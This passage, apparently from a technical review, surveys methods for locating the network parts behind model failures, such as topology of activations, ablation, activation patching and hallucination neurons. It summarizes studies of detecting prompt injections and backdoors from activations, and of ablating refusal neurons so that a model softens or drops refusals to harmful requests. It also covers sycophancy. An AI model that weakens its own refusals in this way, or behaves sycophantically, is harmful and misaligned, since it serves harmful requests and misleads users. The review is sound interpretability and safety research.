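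Even if the hypothesis is correct, it identifies a large class of connections rather than a particular fault. On CIFAR-10, this class makes up 30% of the connections in the layers analysed. The researchers also chose those layers in advance, so they cannot tell from their results whether the failure began earlier in the network.

Analysing more of the network takes longer, because computing time grows in proportion to q. *Topological Uncertainty* (2021) divides the network into separate graphs, one for each pair of neighbouring layers, and measures whether a new input activates them as the training inputs did. It is therefore also a method for recognizing unusual inputs, and is not presented as a way to find a faulty connection.

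### Activations as points in language models

Language models have billions of connections, so most topological studies of them ignore the connections and treat activations as points in space. They link the closest points first, then points farther and farther apart, and record the distances at which separate groups merge. They also count loops, which are rings of points around an empty region.

*The Shape of Adversarial Influence* (Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues, 2025) applied this approach to six models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters. In the main comparison, each point was one layer's activations at the last token of a prompt. Some prompts were clean, and others included retrieved text with an injected instruction. The points for the injected prompts were more spread out and generally formed fewer but longer-lasting loops. The researchers call this pattern "topological compression"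 and also found it in two models with a planted backdoor.

A classifier that used these measurements perfectly separated clean from injected prompts in every layer tested. However, it classified samples of 4,096 prompts, while the linear methods it was compared with classified single prompts. One of those methods was already at least 99.5% accurate in all five layers tested in Mistral 7B. The samples also overlapped, since 64 samples of 4,096 clean prompts would need 262,144 different prompts and the whole collection had about 62,000. Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology*, caution that overlapping samples are not independent observations.

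The difference may also have little to do with failure. Fay and colleagues measured how activations spread among their nearest neighbours in the middle layers. Prompts with an injected instruction differed from clean prompts in the same direction whether the model obeyed the instruction or ignored it. This suggests that the measure responds to the injected text even when the attack fails.

A second analysis comes closer to locating failures. For each pair of consecutive layers, Fay and colleagues plotted every neuron position as a point, with its activation in one layer on one axis and its activation in the next layer on the other. In Mistral 7B, the loops in these plots began to differ strongly between clean and injected prompts around layer 12. The difference disappeared when the researchers shuffled the neuron positions, so it depended on which activations they paired. This suggests a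 range of layers where the processing differs, but the researchers do not interpret the loops or trace them to a particular fault.

Some of these measurements can be described more simply. The most informative one in the main comparison was the average distance at which groups merged. Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2026) note in *TIPS* that these distances equal the lengths of the links in a minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the points. So the main result is largely that the injected prompts' activations lie farther apart, possibly because the injected instructions made the text more varied.

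Topology can add information to measures such as the variance and average distance of the activations. When Malhotra and colleagues followed four models through fine-tuning, those two measures captured an early change but soon returned to their usual levels, while a topological measure based on loops remained elevated.

Jiang and colleagues used topology to recognize ill-posed questions, such as ambiguous ones. They treated each token of a question as a point and summarized the points of one layer in seven numbers. A classifier using these numbers scored an average of 78.6% over eight models, compared with 75.5% for one using seven selected neurons, although the neuron-based classifier scored higher on three of the models.

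They then altered activations in the chosen layer to encourage the model to ask for clarification or decline to answer. In tests on two models, an average of 51% of responses were acceptable, compared with 27% for the neuron-based method. This is evidence that changing the layer affects the response, but they used topology only to choose similar examples from which to calculate the change. The topological method also altered the whole layer, whereas the neuron-based method altered only seven neurons, which may explain part of the gain.

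### Graphs of attention and reasoning

Bazarova, Volodichev and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs*, studied individual attention heads, using answers that should rely on a supplied text. For each head, they built a graph in which the distance between two tokens is 1 minus the attention between them. They set all distances within the prompt to zero, then calculated the total length of the links needed to connect every answer token to the prompt.

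Suppose an answer has two tokens. If one attaches to the prompt with an attention of 0.7 and the other attaches to that token with 0.6, the links have lengths of 0.3 and 0.4, and the average is 0.35. If the strongest available attentions are only 0.2 and 0.1, the average is 0.85. A high average means that the head draws little on the prompt.

For each head, the researchers subtracted the average for supported answers from the average for unsupported ones. The same four heads in Mistral-7B stood out on three datasets, as did three heads in Llama-2-7B. With Mistral-7B, the AUC of a detector that averaged at most ten heads ranged from 0.60 to 0.96 across five datasets.

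Some of the selected heads are associated with copying. A copying head would draw less on the prompt whenever the model wrote something absent from it, whatever the reason. The heads may therefore cause an unsupported answer, or they may only reflect it.

*HalluZig* (2026) tracks how the attention graph changes from layer to layer, also to detect false or unsupported answers. Its main limitation is the amount of computation it needs for long texts.

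*Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) provides the closest counterpart to an induced graph in a language model, building one graph for each step of the model's written reasoning. The graph's points are interpretable features and tokens, and its links are their estimated influence on one another. A classifier then uses the graph's structure to predict whether the step is correct. Because each point has a recognizable meaning, researchers can trace an unusual graph back to particular features and test them.

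## Testing whether a located part causes the failure

A neuron that responds differently when a network fails need not have caused the failure. Suppose a neuron N becomes more active whenever a classifier labels an altered panda "monkey". Four arrangements would produce that pattern (M is some other neuron):

| Role of N | Chain |
|---|---|
| Starts the failure | altered pixels → N → later neurons → "monkey" |
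| Passes it on | altered pixels → M → N → "monkey" |
| Reacts to it | altered pixels → M → "monkey", and M → N |
| Accompanies it | altered pixels → M → "monkey", and altered pixels → N |

Changing the activation of a located part N can change the label if N starts the failure or passes it on, but not if N only reacts to the failure or accompanies it, because then no route leads from N to the label. Feature 17,491 in GPT-2 small, which tracked the word "keys", probably only accompanied the failures, since switching it off did not raise the model's accuracy.

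A researcher can test whether N starts the failure or passes it on by restoring the neurons that feed N and checking whether N returns to normal. But earlier activations determine later ones, so a search for the first abnormal response always leads back to the altered pixels.

### Switching a part off

Ablation takes three steps:

1. Run the network on an input and record the output.
2. Run it again on the same input, but replace the candidate's activation with zero as soon as the network computes it.
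3. Let the later layers continue from the changed value, and compare the two outputs.

Zero is an arbitrary replacement for a neuron's output. It disturbs a neuron that usually outputs 5 much more than one that usually outputs 0.1. Many researchers therefore use the neuron's average activation instead, which *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes as slightly more principled.

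Ablating parts of a failing run can only reveal those whose activity contributes to the failure. In the three-neuron network from the start of the report, neuron A had an activation of 0 on the altered input, so ablating it there changes nothing, although restoring its normal activation corrects the answer. Ablating A on the normal input lowers the logit from 0.30 to −0.10 and changes the answer from "panda" to "monkey". The network therefore needs A to recognize the panda, but A might not be the cause when the network misclassifies some other picture.

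Ablation also removes all of a part's functions at once. When a language model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", it uses the facts that the text is English, the sentence is about a place and the landmark is the Colosseum. Ablating a part that handles any of these could make the answer wrong.

### Copying activations between two runs

Activation patching is more selective because the researcher chooses how the two runs differ. Copying activations from "The Louvre is in" into the Colosseum run changes the landmark but not the language or the kind of question. Copying from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence would instead locate the parts that handle language.

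To study a failure, a researcher can copy normal activations into the failing run:

1. Run the network on the normal input and store its activations.
2. Run it on the abnormal input, but overwrite the candidate's activation with the stored one.
3. Let the later layers compute from this mixture, and see whether the correct answer returns.
4. Repeat for every candidate.

A researcher can test a located part by copying its activations from the normal run into the abnormal run. If the correct answer returns, restoring that part was sufficient to correct the failure. The researcher can also copy the part's abnormal activations into the normal run. If the answer then becomes wrong, the part's normal activations were necessary for the correct answer.

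Heimersheim and Nanda show with a small example that the two directions can give different results. Suppose neurons A and B both respond abnormally in the failing run, and the researcher patches only A:

| | Correct answer needs both A and B | Either A or B is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Normal activation of A copied into the failing run | still wrong | corrected |
| Abnormal activation of A copied into the normal run | becomes wrong | still correct |

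When a failure involves two neurons, A and B, a researcher who runs only one kind of test can miss A's role. Restoring A alone won't correct the failing run if the network needs both neurons, and disrupting A alone won't break the normal run if either one is enough.

Restoring a part's normal activation can also correct the output even when the failure began earlier in the network. Suppose an attention head copies the word "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words to predict "Prize". A researcher replaces both words with random ones, then restores the neuron's normal activation. The model predicts "Prize" again, although the head is still abnormal, because the neuron's stored activation includes the head's contribution. In the extreme case, copying the normal logits into the failing run always corrects the answer but doesn't show where the failure began.

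Path patching lets a copied activation reach only one chosen later part of the network. This can show whether part A affects the output through part B, or affects it directly while part B strengthens or weakens the signal.

### Measuring the recovery

Most patches correct a failure only partly. To measure how much, researchers compare the difference between the logits of the right and wrong answers in three runs:

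recovery = (patched − abnormal) / (normal − abnormal)

Suppose the difference is +4 in the normal run, −2 in the failing run and +1 after the patch. The recovery is (1 − (−2)) / (4 − (−2)) = 3/6 = 0.5. A recovery of 0 means the patch had no effect, 1 means it restored the normal difference, and a negative value means it made the failure worse. In the three-neuron network, restoring A gives a recovery of 0.83 and restoring B gives 0.17.

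Recovery does not show whether the label changed. In the +4 and −2 example, any recovery above one third makes the difference positive and corrects the answer. If the failing run had a difference of −8 instead, the patch would have to recover more than two thirds.

Two patches with the same recovery can also do different things, as these invented logits show:

| | "Panda" logit | "Monkey" logit | Difference |
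|---|---|---|---|
| Normal run | 10 | 6 | +4 |
| Failing run | 5 | 7 | −2 |
| Patch that strengthens "panda" | 8 | 7 | +1 |
| Patch that weakens "monkey" | 5 | 4 | +1 |

The patch may weaken "monkey" only because it damages the network. Indiscriminate damage tends to weaken whichever answer the network ranks highest, which in a failing run is the wrong one. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend also checking the individual logits.

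Using probabilities instead of logits can change which parts look important. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) patched GPT-2 XL on factual prompts. The last word-piece of the subject stood out by a ratio of 4.33 when they measured probability, but only 1.22 when they measured the logit difference.

### Patching GoogLeNet on adversarial images

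In a 2024 Stanford student project, *What Can Activation Patching Tell Us About Adversarial Examples?*, Rathi and Yu applied activation patching to GoogLeNet, a 22-layer image classifier. They used 256 photographs and an adversarial copy of each with a randomly chosen target label. The network classified 74.22% of the photographs correctly and none of the copies.

For each pair, they copied the normal activations of feature maps, which they call neurons, into the adversarial run one at a time. One neuron stood out for every image, with a recovery about 0.20 higher than the average neuron's. In one example, its recovery was 0.208, compared with 0.002 for the average neuron.

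They also searched for small circuits by starting from the whole network and discarding neurons whose recovery was below 0.1. Most of the resulting circuits had two or three neurons, and the largest had eleven. The average recovery was 0.261. In one case, patching a circuit changed the network's prediction from "ox" back to "wooden spoon" with 99.83% confidence.

Rathi and Yu conclude that patching single neurons or circuits can restore the original class, but they do not report how often this happened. A recovery of 0.20 corrects the label only if the logit difference on the normal input is more than four times as large as on the abnormal input. In the examples they show, the network was more than 99.9% confident in the wrong label, so most single-neuron patches probably left the label wrong.

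The neuron that stood out was rarely the same from one image to the next:

| Pairs compared | Different standout neurons |
|---|---|
| 256 photographs, random target labels | 184 |
| One photograph, 256 target labels | 54 |
| 256 photographs, one target label | 87 |

The same neurons stood out more often when the photograph or the target label stayed fixed, but neither alone determined which neuron stood out. The circuits also differed from image to image. This is strong evidence that no single faulty place causes this network's adversarial errors. Each of the 184 neurons stood out for only 1.4 images on average, so repairing one would leave almost all the failures in place.

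Of the 256 standout neurons, 254 were in layer 32 or later, by the researchers' count of convolutional layers. Rathi and Yu infer that the network processes normal and adversarial images similarly at first, which agrees with the panda case. But a late neuron's normal activation already reflects what earlier layers computed, as in the "Nobel Peace Prize" example. If the alteration disturbed hundreds of early neurons slightly, restoring them one at a time would show almost no effect.

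### Perturbation Probing

Patching every neuron separately takes one run per neuron, which is expensive in a language model with hundreds of thousands of them. Liu, Li and Wu (2026), in *Perturbation Probing*, rank the neurons first and test only the highest-ranked. Their method runs the model twice per prompt, once on the original and once on a copy altered to change the behaviour under study. For sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's false claims, the two prompts contain a correct and an incorrect premise. Each neuron's score is

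score = c × (activation on the altered prompt − activation on the original)

Here c is calculated from the weights and measures how strongly the neuron's output favours one kind of first word over another, such as "No" over "Yes". If c is 0.5 and the activation falls by 4, the score is −2, which means the neuron lowered the gap between the two groups of logits by about 2. The researchers then ablate and patch the top neurons, which takes about 150 further runs.

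The method was applied to 13 models from four families, and eight behaviours were tested on one of them, Qwen3-4B. Ablating the 50 highest-ranked neurons reduced the logit gap by 64% for refusing harmful requests and by 80% for sycophancy. It had no effect on the other six behaviours, which included arithmetic, factual recall and choice of language. Many of those neurons reacted strongly to the altered prompt, so comparing activations alone would have identified them as candidates.

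The refusal neurons passed tests in both directions. Copying their activations from harmful prompts into harmless ones made the model refuse all six harmless requests tested. Restoring their original activations on the altered prompts gave a recovery of 107.7%. Ablating 50 random neurons from the same layers changed the gap by only 0.2%.

Even so, the neurons mostly controlled the wording of a refusal. Ablating them changed the form of the response to 80% of 520 harmful requests, but the model complied with only three, adding disclaimers each time. More often, it replaced its standard refusal with a warning that the act was illegal. The logit gap measured which words the model was likely to start with, and this poorly predicted whether it would help.

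This is hard to reconcile with a smaller test on the prompts used to find the neurons, where Liu, Li and Wu count 12 of 14 refusals as turning into compliance after the top 50 neurons were ablated. The larger test put warnings without a formal refusal in a separate category, which may explain the discrepancy.

The results also varied between models. Ablating refusal neurons reduced the gap by 39% in Llama-3.2-3B and had no effect in Gemma-2-9B. Qwen3.5-2B abandoned correct answers on 36.7% of 30 questions when a user objected, and ablating 20 sycophancy neurons stopped this. But ablating 10 of these neurons also stopped the model from correcting users' false claims, which it had done on 51.5% of 200 prompts before ablation. These neurons cannot simply be called defective, because they contributed to correct behaviour as well as to a failure.

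In SmolLM3-3B, 26 neurons ranked highly for more than one of three behaviours: sycophancy, tool use and writing code. Ablating all 26 changed none of the behaviours. Liu, Li and Wu conclude that shared neurons contribute weakly to many tasks, while the neurons that cause a behaviour are specific to it. The evidence for this is weak for sycophancy, because ablating 200 sycophancy neurons in that model reduced the gap by only 5%. It is stronger for code, because ablating the code neurons did affect how readily the model wrote code.

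### Activations the network would not produce itself

Patching mixes two runs, which may create a state that no real input would produce. The result could then be misleading, much as copying a memory address could crash Zeller's compiler for an unrelated reason. Grant and colleagues (2025) found in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that such states are common across many kinds of intervention. They can be harmless or can activate parts of the network that normal inputs do not.

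One way to test for general disruption is to check whether the patched activations look natural. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that interventions on the language model Gemma 3 left activations within their usual range, with a similarity to the originals above 0.99. Interventions at a neighbouring position in the text shifted the activations by a comparable amount but affected the model's stated confidence very differently, so general disruption does not explain the result.

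Natural-looking activations are not enough to show that an intervention's result can be trusted. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways stayed inactive on every ordinary test prompt but could become active when an intervention pushed the model outside its normal range. Switching them off showed which interventions had produced the expected answer only through them. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", two standard measures of distance from natural activations did worse than chance at identifying these interventions, with AUCs of 0.21 to 0.46.

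Liu and Chen used a better test, restricting each later neuron to its range on normal inputs and measuring how much of the model's preference for its answer disappeared. In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions, including ordinary patching, depended heavily on activity outside that range. This is reassuring, but the test can miss misleading successes. It detected 80% to 94% of them when planted pathways pushed individual neurons out of range, and at most 2.6% when only the combination of activations was unusual.

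Interventions that a computer optimizes to produce a given answer are riskier. Liu and Chen trained such interventions on models with planted pathways. On the "he" or "she" task, 81% to 100% of the successes relied mainly on pathways that pushed individual neurons out of range. Their experiments covered grammar and pronoun tasks in models with up to 7 billion parameters, so it is unclear how well the results apply to adversarial images or jailbreak prompts.

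### Compensation by other parts

Ablation can make an important part look unimportant because other parts may compensate for its removal. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they removed one attention layer from a language model, another layer's effect increased. Heimersheim and Nanda estimate that such compensation offsets about 70% of the lost effect. At that rate, removing a part that contributes 1.0 to a logit would lower the logit by only 0.3.

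Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found incomplete compensation in models of different sizes and families, and doubted that a single mechanism could explain it. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, propose one. In their account, the compensating parts were already counteracting the ablated part before the ablation, rather than switching on after it, and this counteraction stops when the part is removed.

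To test this, they changed the strength of a signal gradually instead of deleting it. The models had to judge statements as true or false, and one or two neurons in each model carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. The contribution of a later part followed a straight line:

contribution = own + γ × λ

The strength λ is 1 in the normal run, 0 when the true-or-false signal is gone, and −1 when it is reversed. If own is 1 and γ is −3, the part contributes −2 normally and +1 once the signal is gone. An ordinary ablation would make it look as if the part had begun to compensate for the lost signal, although its γ never changed.

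Of 81 later parts in four models, 68 had a γ reliably different from zero, and 52 of those opposed the main signal. Lines fitted to three signal strengths predicted the parts' contributions at strengths in between, with a typical error of 9% of each part's range. The linear fit held only between the normal and fully reversed signal. The 52 to 16 split may not be representative, because the researchers chose parts that promote or suppress words related to truth. Testing several strengths can reveal compensation that a single ablation would not show.

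### Effects spread over many parts

Testing one part at a time works poorly when many parts each contribute a little. Liu, Li and Wu measured the effects of single refusal neurons in four models, and in two of them the effects were too small to distinguish from noise.

Testing neurons in groups can reveal effects that testing them separately misses. In Qwen3.5-2B, ablating two sycophancy neurons separately changed the answers to one and two prompts, respectively, while ablating them together changed the answers to five. But a model with 350,208 neurons has about 61 billion pairs, too many to test. Researchers have to choose groups from a ranking, so they don't test neurons that the ranking misses.

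Restoring a larger group of parts also locates the failure less precisely. Restoring an entire layer may correct every failure without showing which part of the layer mattered. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest judging a result by both the performance recovered and the share of parts restored, so that recovering 80% of performance with 1% of the parts is a better result than recovering 90% with 10%.

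### Whether the located part is the best place to edit

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found that the place where patching locates a fact in a model is not necessarily the best place to edit that fact. They used Causal Tracing, a form of patching that copies normal activations into a run on a noisy input, and its results did not indicate which layer to edit.

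Other researchers think better localization would help. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) hypothesizes that edits should target the stage where a model looks up a fact, because methods that trace effects on the output may instead find the stage where it only extracts the answer. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) describes a method that locates individual neurons. On the paper's main dataset, the method changed facts more successfully than other methods that locate before editing and did less damage to unrelated facts, but the model's text became somewhat less fluent.

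*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) argues that even a very successful edit is weak evidence that a behavior is located in the edited part. Wang and Veitch studied truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, a language model with 1,024 attention heads, and used small classifiers to find the 16 heads whose activations best separated true answers from false ones. A simple edit worked much better on those heads than on 16 random ones. They then trained the best edit they could find for each set. Editing the located heads worked about as well as retraining the model's attention layers without restricting the change to particular heads, but editing random heads often worked just as well. When they edited 24 random heads one at a time, five were as effective on their own.

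Ordinary patching is less flexible than a trained edit because it can only insert activations that the network produced on another input. It still needs the same comparison with random parts, which the refusal experiment made using 50 random neurons.

*LACUNA* (2026) stores certain facts in model parameters chosen in advance, so researchers can check whether a localization method finds the right parameters. Comparing the method with another one would show only whether the two agree. However, facts stored in chosen parameters may be easier to find than those a model learns in ordinary training.

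## Neurons that distinguish false from correct answers in language models

Researchers call a language model's false statements hallucinations when the text is fluent and confident. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons that are more active during false answers than during correct ones. They reported that fewer than one neuron in a thousand is enough to predict whether a model's answer is false or correct. They also claimed that these neurons make models too compliant and arise early in training. Two studies from 2026 tested parts of this work, with mixed results.

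### Collecting the answers

The questions came from TriviaQA, a collection of general-knowledge questions with short answers. A model picks its words partly at random, so a single wrong answer may be due to chance. Gao and colleagues therefore sampled ten answers to each question and kept only questions that the model answered correctly all ten times or wrongly all ten times. Replies such as "I don't know" did not count as wrong answers. This gave 1,000 examples of each kind.

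The filter removes most of the effect of luck, but the two groups still contain different questions. Questions a model always gets wrong are probably about more obscure subjects, so a neuron that responds to obscure names could also separate the groups.

GPT-4o, another language model, then marked the words that contained the answer. In "The answer is Paris", for example, only "Paris" can be true or false. The researchers averaged each neuron's contribution over these answer words, and separately over the rest of the reply.

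They studied neurons in the feed-forward layers, which alternate with the attention heads. Each of these neurons adds a list of numbers to its layer's output, namely its activation multiplied by its outgoing weights. The contribution is the size of that list relative to the layer's whole output:

contribution = length of (activation × outgoing weights) / length of the layer's output

The length of a list is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. A neuron with an activation of 2 and outgoing weights of 0.3 and 0.4 adds the list (0.6, 0.8), which has a length of 1. If the layer's output has a length of 50, the neuron's contribution is 1/50, or 0.02. A length is never negative, so this measure cannot show whether a neuron makes the false answer more or less likely.

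### Selecting the neurons

To choose among hundreds of thousands of neurons, Gao and colleagues used logistic regression. This method gives each neuron *j* a weight θⱼ, multiplies the neuron's contribution xⱼ by that weight, and turns the total into a probability:

probability of hallucination = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + …))

The fit looks for the weights that minimize

prediction error + λ × (|θ₁| + |θ₂| + …)

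The second term, called an L1 penalty, grows with the absolute value of each weight. It pushes most weights to exactly zero, and a larger λ leaves fewer neurons. The researchers tried several values of λ and kept the one with the highest sum of the classifier's accuracy on held-out examples and the model's performance on TriviaQA with the selected neurons suppressed.

Only the answer words in false replies were positive examples. The answer words in correct replies and all other words in both kinds of reply were negative examples. A neuron therefore gains no positive weight just for being active whenever the model names something or throughout a reply. The neurons with positive weights are the "H-neurons". (The paper's printed formula labels correct answers as the positive class, but this contradicts its text and is probably an error.)

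The researchers tested the classifiers on one sampled answer per question, with equal numbers of correct and false answers, so guessing would score 50%. They trained each classifier only on TriviaQA, then applied it to three other collections. NQ-Open has general questions that can be answered from Wikipedia, BioASQ has biomedical questions, and NonExist has questions about invented things, such as who manufactures a medicine called "volor pri octacap". The table gives the accuracy in percent, with the accuracy for the same number of randomly chosen neurons in brackets.

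| Model | H-neurons per 1,000 | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | BioASQ | NonExist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.10 | 76.9 (62.0) | 70.7 (59.7) | 71.0 (56.0) | 71.9 (56.9) |
| Mistral 7B | 0.35 | 78.4 (61.7) | 71.5 (56.1) | 75.5 (59.4) | 91.1 (80.9) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.02 | 70.1 (56.1) | 63.3 (53.0) | 66.0 (52.9) | 43.1 (50.6) |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.01 | 81.0 (61.1) | 71.3 (56.8) | 69.5 (52.8) | 86.6 (57.4) |
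| Gemma 3 27B | 0.18 | 83.6 (65.2) | 68.6 (58.5) | 72.0 (61.8) | 95.9 (58.2) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.01 | 82.7 (68.4) | 67.2 (58.9) | 74.3 (66.9) | 96.7 (69.6) |

Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers of 14,336 such neurons, so its share of 0.02 per thousand comes to about nine neurons. It is striking that a classifier using so few neurons gets 70% of answers right, but it is wrong about more than a third of the answers on NQ-Open and BioASQ.

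On NonExist, the H-neuron classifier for Llama 3.1 8B did worse than both random neurons and guessing, although Gao and colleagues say that H-neurons beat random neurons in every setting. NonExist is also an easier kind of test. Nobody can correctly answer a question about an invented medicine, so a "faithful" reply must decline to answer. The classifier may only have to tell answering from declining, which could explain why about 160 random neurons reached 80.9% in Mistral 7B.

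### Raising and lowering the neurons

To find out what the H-neurons do, the researchers multiplied their activations by factors from 0 (switched off) to 3 (tripled) while the model wrote. They expected the neurons to promote what they call over-compliance, the tendency to satisfy a request even at the expense of truth or safety. On this view, a model that invents an answer is complying with the expectation that it will give one. They measured four kinds of compliance:

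- accepting a false premise, such as a question about a cat's feathers
- adopting false information supplied in the prompt
- abandoning a correct answer after the user writes "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"
- answering a harmful request wrapped in a jailbreak template

Compliance generally rose with the factor on all four. The average slope was about 3.0 for the three smaller models and 2.4 for the three larger ones. If these are percentage points per unit, raising the factor from 0 (switched off) to 3 (tripled) increased compliance by about 9 points in the smaller models and 7 in the larger ones. Some curves dipped along the way. As the factor grew, Gemma 3 4B gave in to the doubting user more often at first and then less often. Gao and colleagues suspect that strong amplification pushes activations outside their normal range.

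These results are only limited evidence that the neurons cause hallucination. The researchers found the neurons by comparing correct and false answers to factual questions, but none of the four tests measures how often a model answers such questions correctly. The test with the doubting user includes some of these questions, but it counts only how often the model abandons a correct answer. The second test counts a model's accuracy on its benchmark as a failure, because the benchmark's correct option is the one stated in the prompt. The paper also doesn't describe scaling random neurons, although the researchers had used random neurons as a control for prediction.

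### Evidence on when the neurons arise

Developers first train a base model to continue text, then train it further to follow instructions. Gao and colleagues applied the classifiers from the instruction-trained models to the corresponding base models, without refitting them. The AUC stayed above 0.5, the level expected from guessing, for all six models on TriviaQA, NQ-Open and BioASQ, and exceeded 0.86 for the two Mistral models on TriviaQA.

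They also measured how much instruction training had changed each neuron's weights, and ranked all neurons from 0 (changed most) to 1 (changed least). The H-neurons of Mistral Small had an average rank of about 0.97, so training had changed them less than almost all other neurons. For the Gemma and Llama models, the paper reports only that the average was at least 0.58. A value of 0.58 would be statistically significant but close to the 0.5 expected of random neurons.

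The signal therefore exists before instruction training, at least in these models. The researchers looked only at finished base models, so it is unknown when the signal appears during pretraining. They suggest that the neurons come from training on next-word prediction, which rewards a fluent continuation whether or not it is true. That is plausible, but they did not test it by varying the training objective.

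### Two neurons with nearly equal activity

An L1 penalty has a well-known weakness when the inputs to a fit resemble one another. Suppose neurons A and B are active on almost the same answers. In one sample of questions, A's average contribution is 1.00 higher on false answers than on correct ones, and B's is 0.98 higher. (Real contributions are much smaller.) To separate the two kinds of answer by a score of 2, the fit can give A a weight of 2/1.00 = 2.00, give B a weight of 2/0.98 = 2.04, or give both a weight of 1.01. A second sample of questions produces slightly different gaps:

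| | First sample | Second sample |
|---|---|---|
| Gap for A | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Gap for B | 0.98 | 1.01 |
| L1 penalty if only A has weight | 2.00 | 2.06 |
| L1 penalty if only B has weight | 2.04 | 1.98 |
| L1 penalty if both share it equally | 2.02 | 2.02 |

The first sample selects neuron A and the second selects neuron B, although neither neuron has changed and the predictions would be nearly the same. Someone who saw only the first result might report A as a hallucination neuron and B as irrelevant.

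An L2 penalty adds up the squares of the weights instead. In the first sample, the penalty is 4.00 for A alone, 4.16 for B alone and 2.04 for an equal split, so the fit keeps both neurons. It also keeps nearly all the other neurons, so researchers who want a short list use L1.

An elastic net combines the L1 and L2 penalties. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026) uses one to look for neurons behind invented references, because the contributions of neighbouring neurons are highly correlated. It repeats the fit on 20 random halves of the data and keeps only neurons selected more than 60% of the time. This removes neurons selected by chance, but it can also remove relevant ones. If the fits alternated between two correlated neurons, each would be selected in about 10 of the 20 fits, and the filter would discard both.

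### Correlated clusters in two Gemma models

Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, checked whether this had happened to the H-neurons. They repeated the selection on Gemma 3 4B and on MedGemma 4B, a medical model from the same family, using 2,000 questions each from TriviaQA, BioASQ and NQ-Open.

Unlike Gao and colleagues, they counted refusals as incorrect, so some of their "hallucinations" may be answers such as "I don't know". They also kept every neuron with a non-zero weight, not only those with a positive weight. Even so, they selected only 9 of the 348,160 neurons in Gemma 3 4B on TriviaQA, whereas Gao and colleagues' share of 0.10 per thousand would be about 35.

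Cavus and colleagues replicated the finding that H-neurons can predict false answers. They say that their results exceed the original ones on two datasets, but they compare an AUC minus 0.5 with a difference in accuracy between H-neurons and random neurons, which are different quantities. A fairer comparison uses the classifiers trained on TriviaQA and their balanced accuracy, which weights correct and false answers equally. For Gemma 3 4B, this was 71% on TriviaQA, 65% on NQ-Open and 78% on BioASQ, against 77%, 71% and 71% in the original study. The agreement is reasonable given that the two studies labelled answers differently.

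Three diagnostics then tested whether the selected neurons were the only ones that could have served:

| Dataset | Selected neurons | With a close substitute | Agreement between resamples | Also chosen with an L2 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 10 | 7 | 0.47 | 1 |
| BioASQ | 8 | 8 | 0.69 | 2 |
| NQ-Open | 4 | 4 | 0.45 | 0 |

(The diagnostics for TriviaQA come from a second run, which selected 10 neurons instead of 9.)

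A neuron has a close substitute if its contribution has a correlation above 0.7 or below -0.7 with that of a neuron outside the selected set. Of the 22 neurons, 19 had a close substitute. The agreement between resamples is the number of neurons two selections share, divided by the number that appear in either, averaged over five refits on resampled data. If two selections have 10 neurons each, a value of 0.47 means they share about six. For the last column, the researchers refitted with an L2 penalty and selected the same number of neurons, taking those with the largest weights. These included only 3 of the original 22.

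This would be expected if the L1 fit picks one representative from each cluster of similar neurons. A short list of neurons is therefore enough for prediction, but it need not be any particular list. *NeuroActiSep* (2026) supports this. It ranks neurons at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written anything. Small sets of selected neurons predicted hallucinations about as well as classifiers that used the model's internal representations, and larger sets of randomly drawn neurons were also competitive. Selection therefore helps mainly when the set has to be very small. The "under 0.1%" in the original claim is the share of neurons one needs to read for prediction, rather than the share that carries the signal.

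### Neurons that recurred

Some neurons were selected more than once. Gemma's lists for TriviaQA and BioASQ shared four neurons, and those for TriviaQA and NQ-Open shared one. The BioASQ and NQ-Open lists shared none, so no neuron appeared on all three. Gemma's TriviaQA list also shared three neurons with MedGemma's BioASQ list, even though both the model and the questions were different.

Two random lists of this size would almost never share even one neuron out of 348,160. Three neurons stand out:

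| Neuron | Where it recurred |
|---|---|
| Layer 16, number 4146 | Gemma on TriviaQA and BioASQ; MedGemma on BioASQ |
| Layer 26, number 3593 | Gemma on TriviaQA and NQ-Open; MedGemma on BioASQ |
| Layer 29, number 5754 | Gemma on TriviaQA; MedGemma on BioASQ |

These three neurons are the best candidates so far for a closer look. Their recurrence between models also fits the claim that further training leaves such neurons largely intact. But Cavus and colleagues caution that each may only represent its cluster, and they did not switch off any of the three individually. Both models belong to one family, so there is no reason to expect neuron 4146 to be significant in a Llama model.

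### Transfer to other questions

A classifier trained on one dataset can work on another even if selecting neurons afresh there would pick different ones. Cavus and colleagues found no overlap between the neurons selected on NQ-Open and those selected on BioASQ, yet a classifier trained on NQ-Open had an AUC of 0.81 on BioASQ, and one trained on BioASQ had an AUC of 0.65 on NQ-Open. All six transfers among the three datasets had AUCs better than guessing. The cut-off between "correct" and "false" transferred less well. The BioASQ classifier ranked answers from the other two datasets somewhat usefully, but at its original cut-off its balanced accuracy was 50%, no better than guessing.

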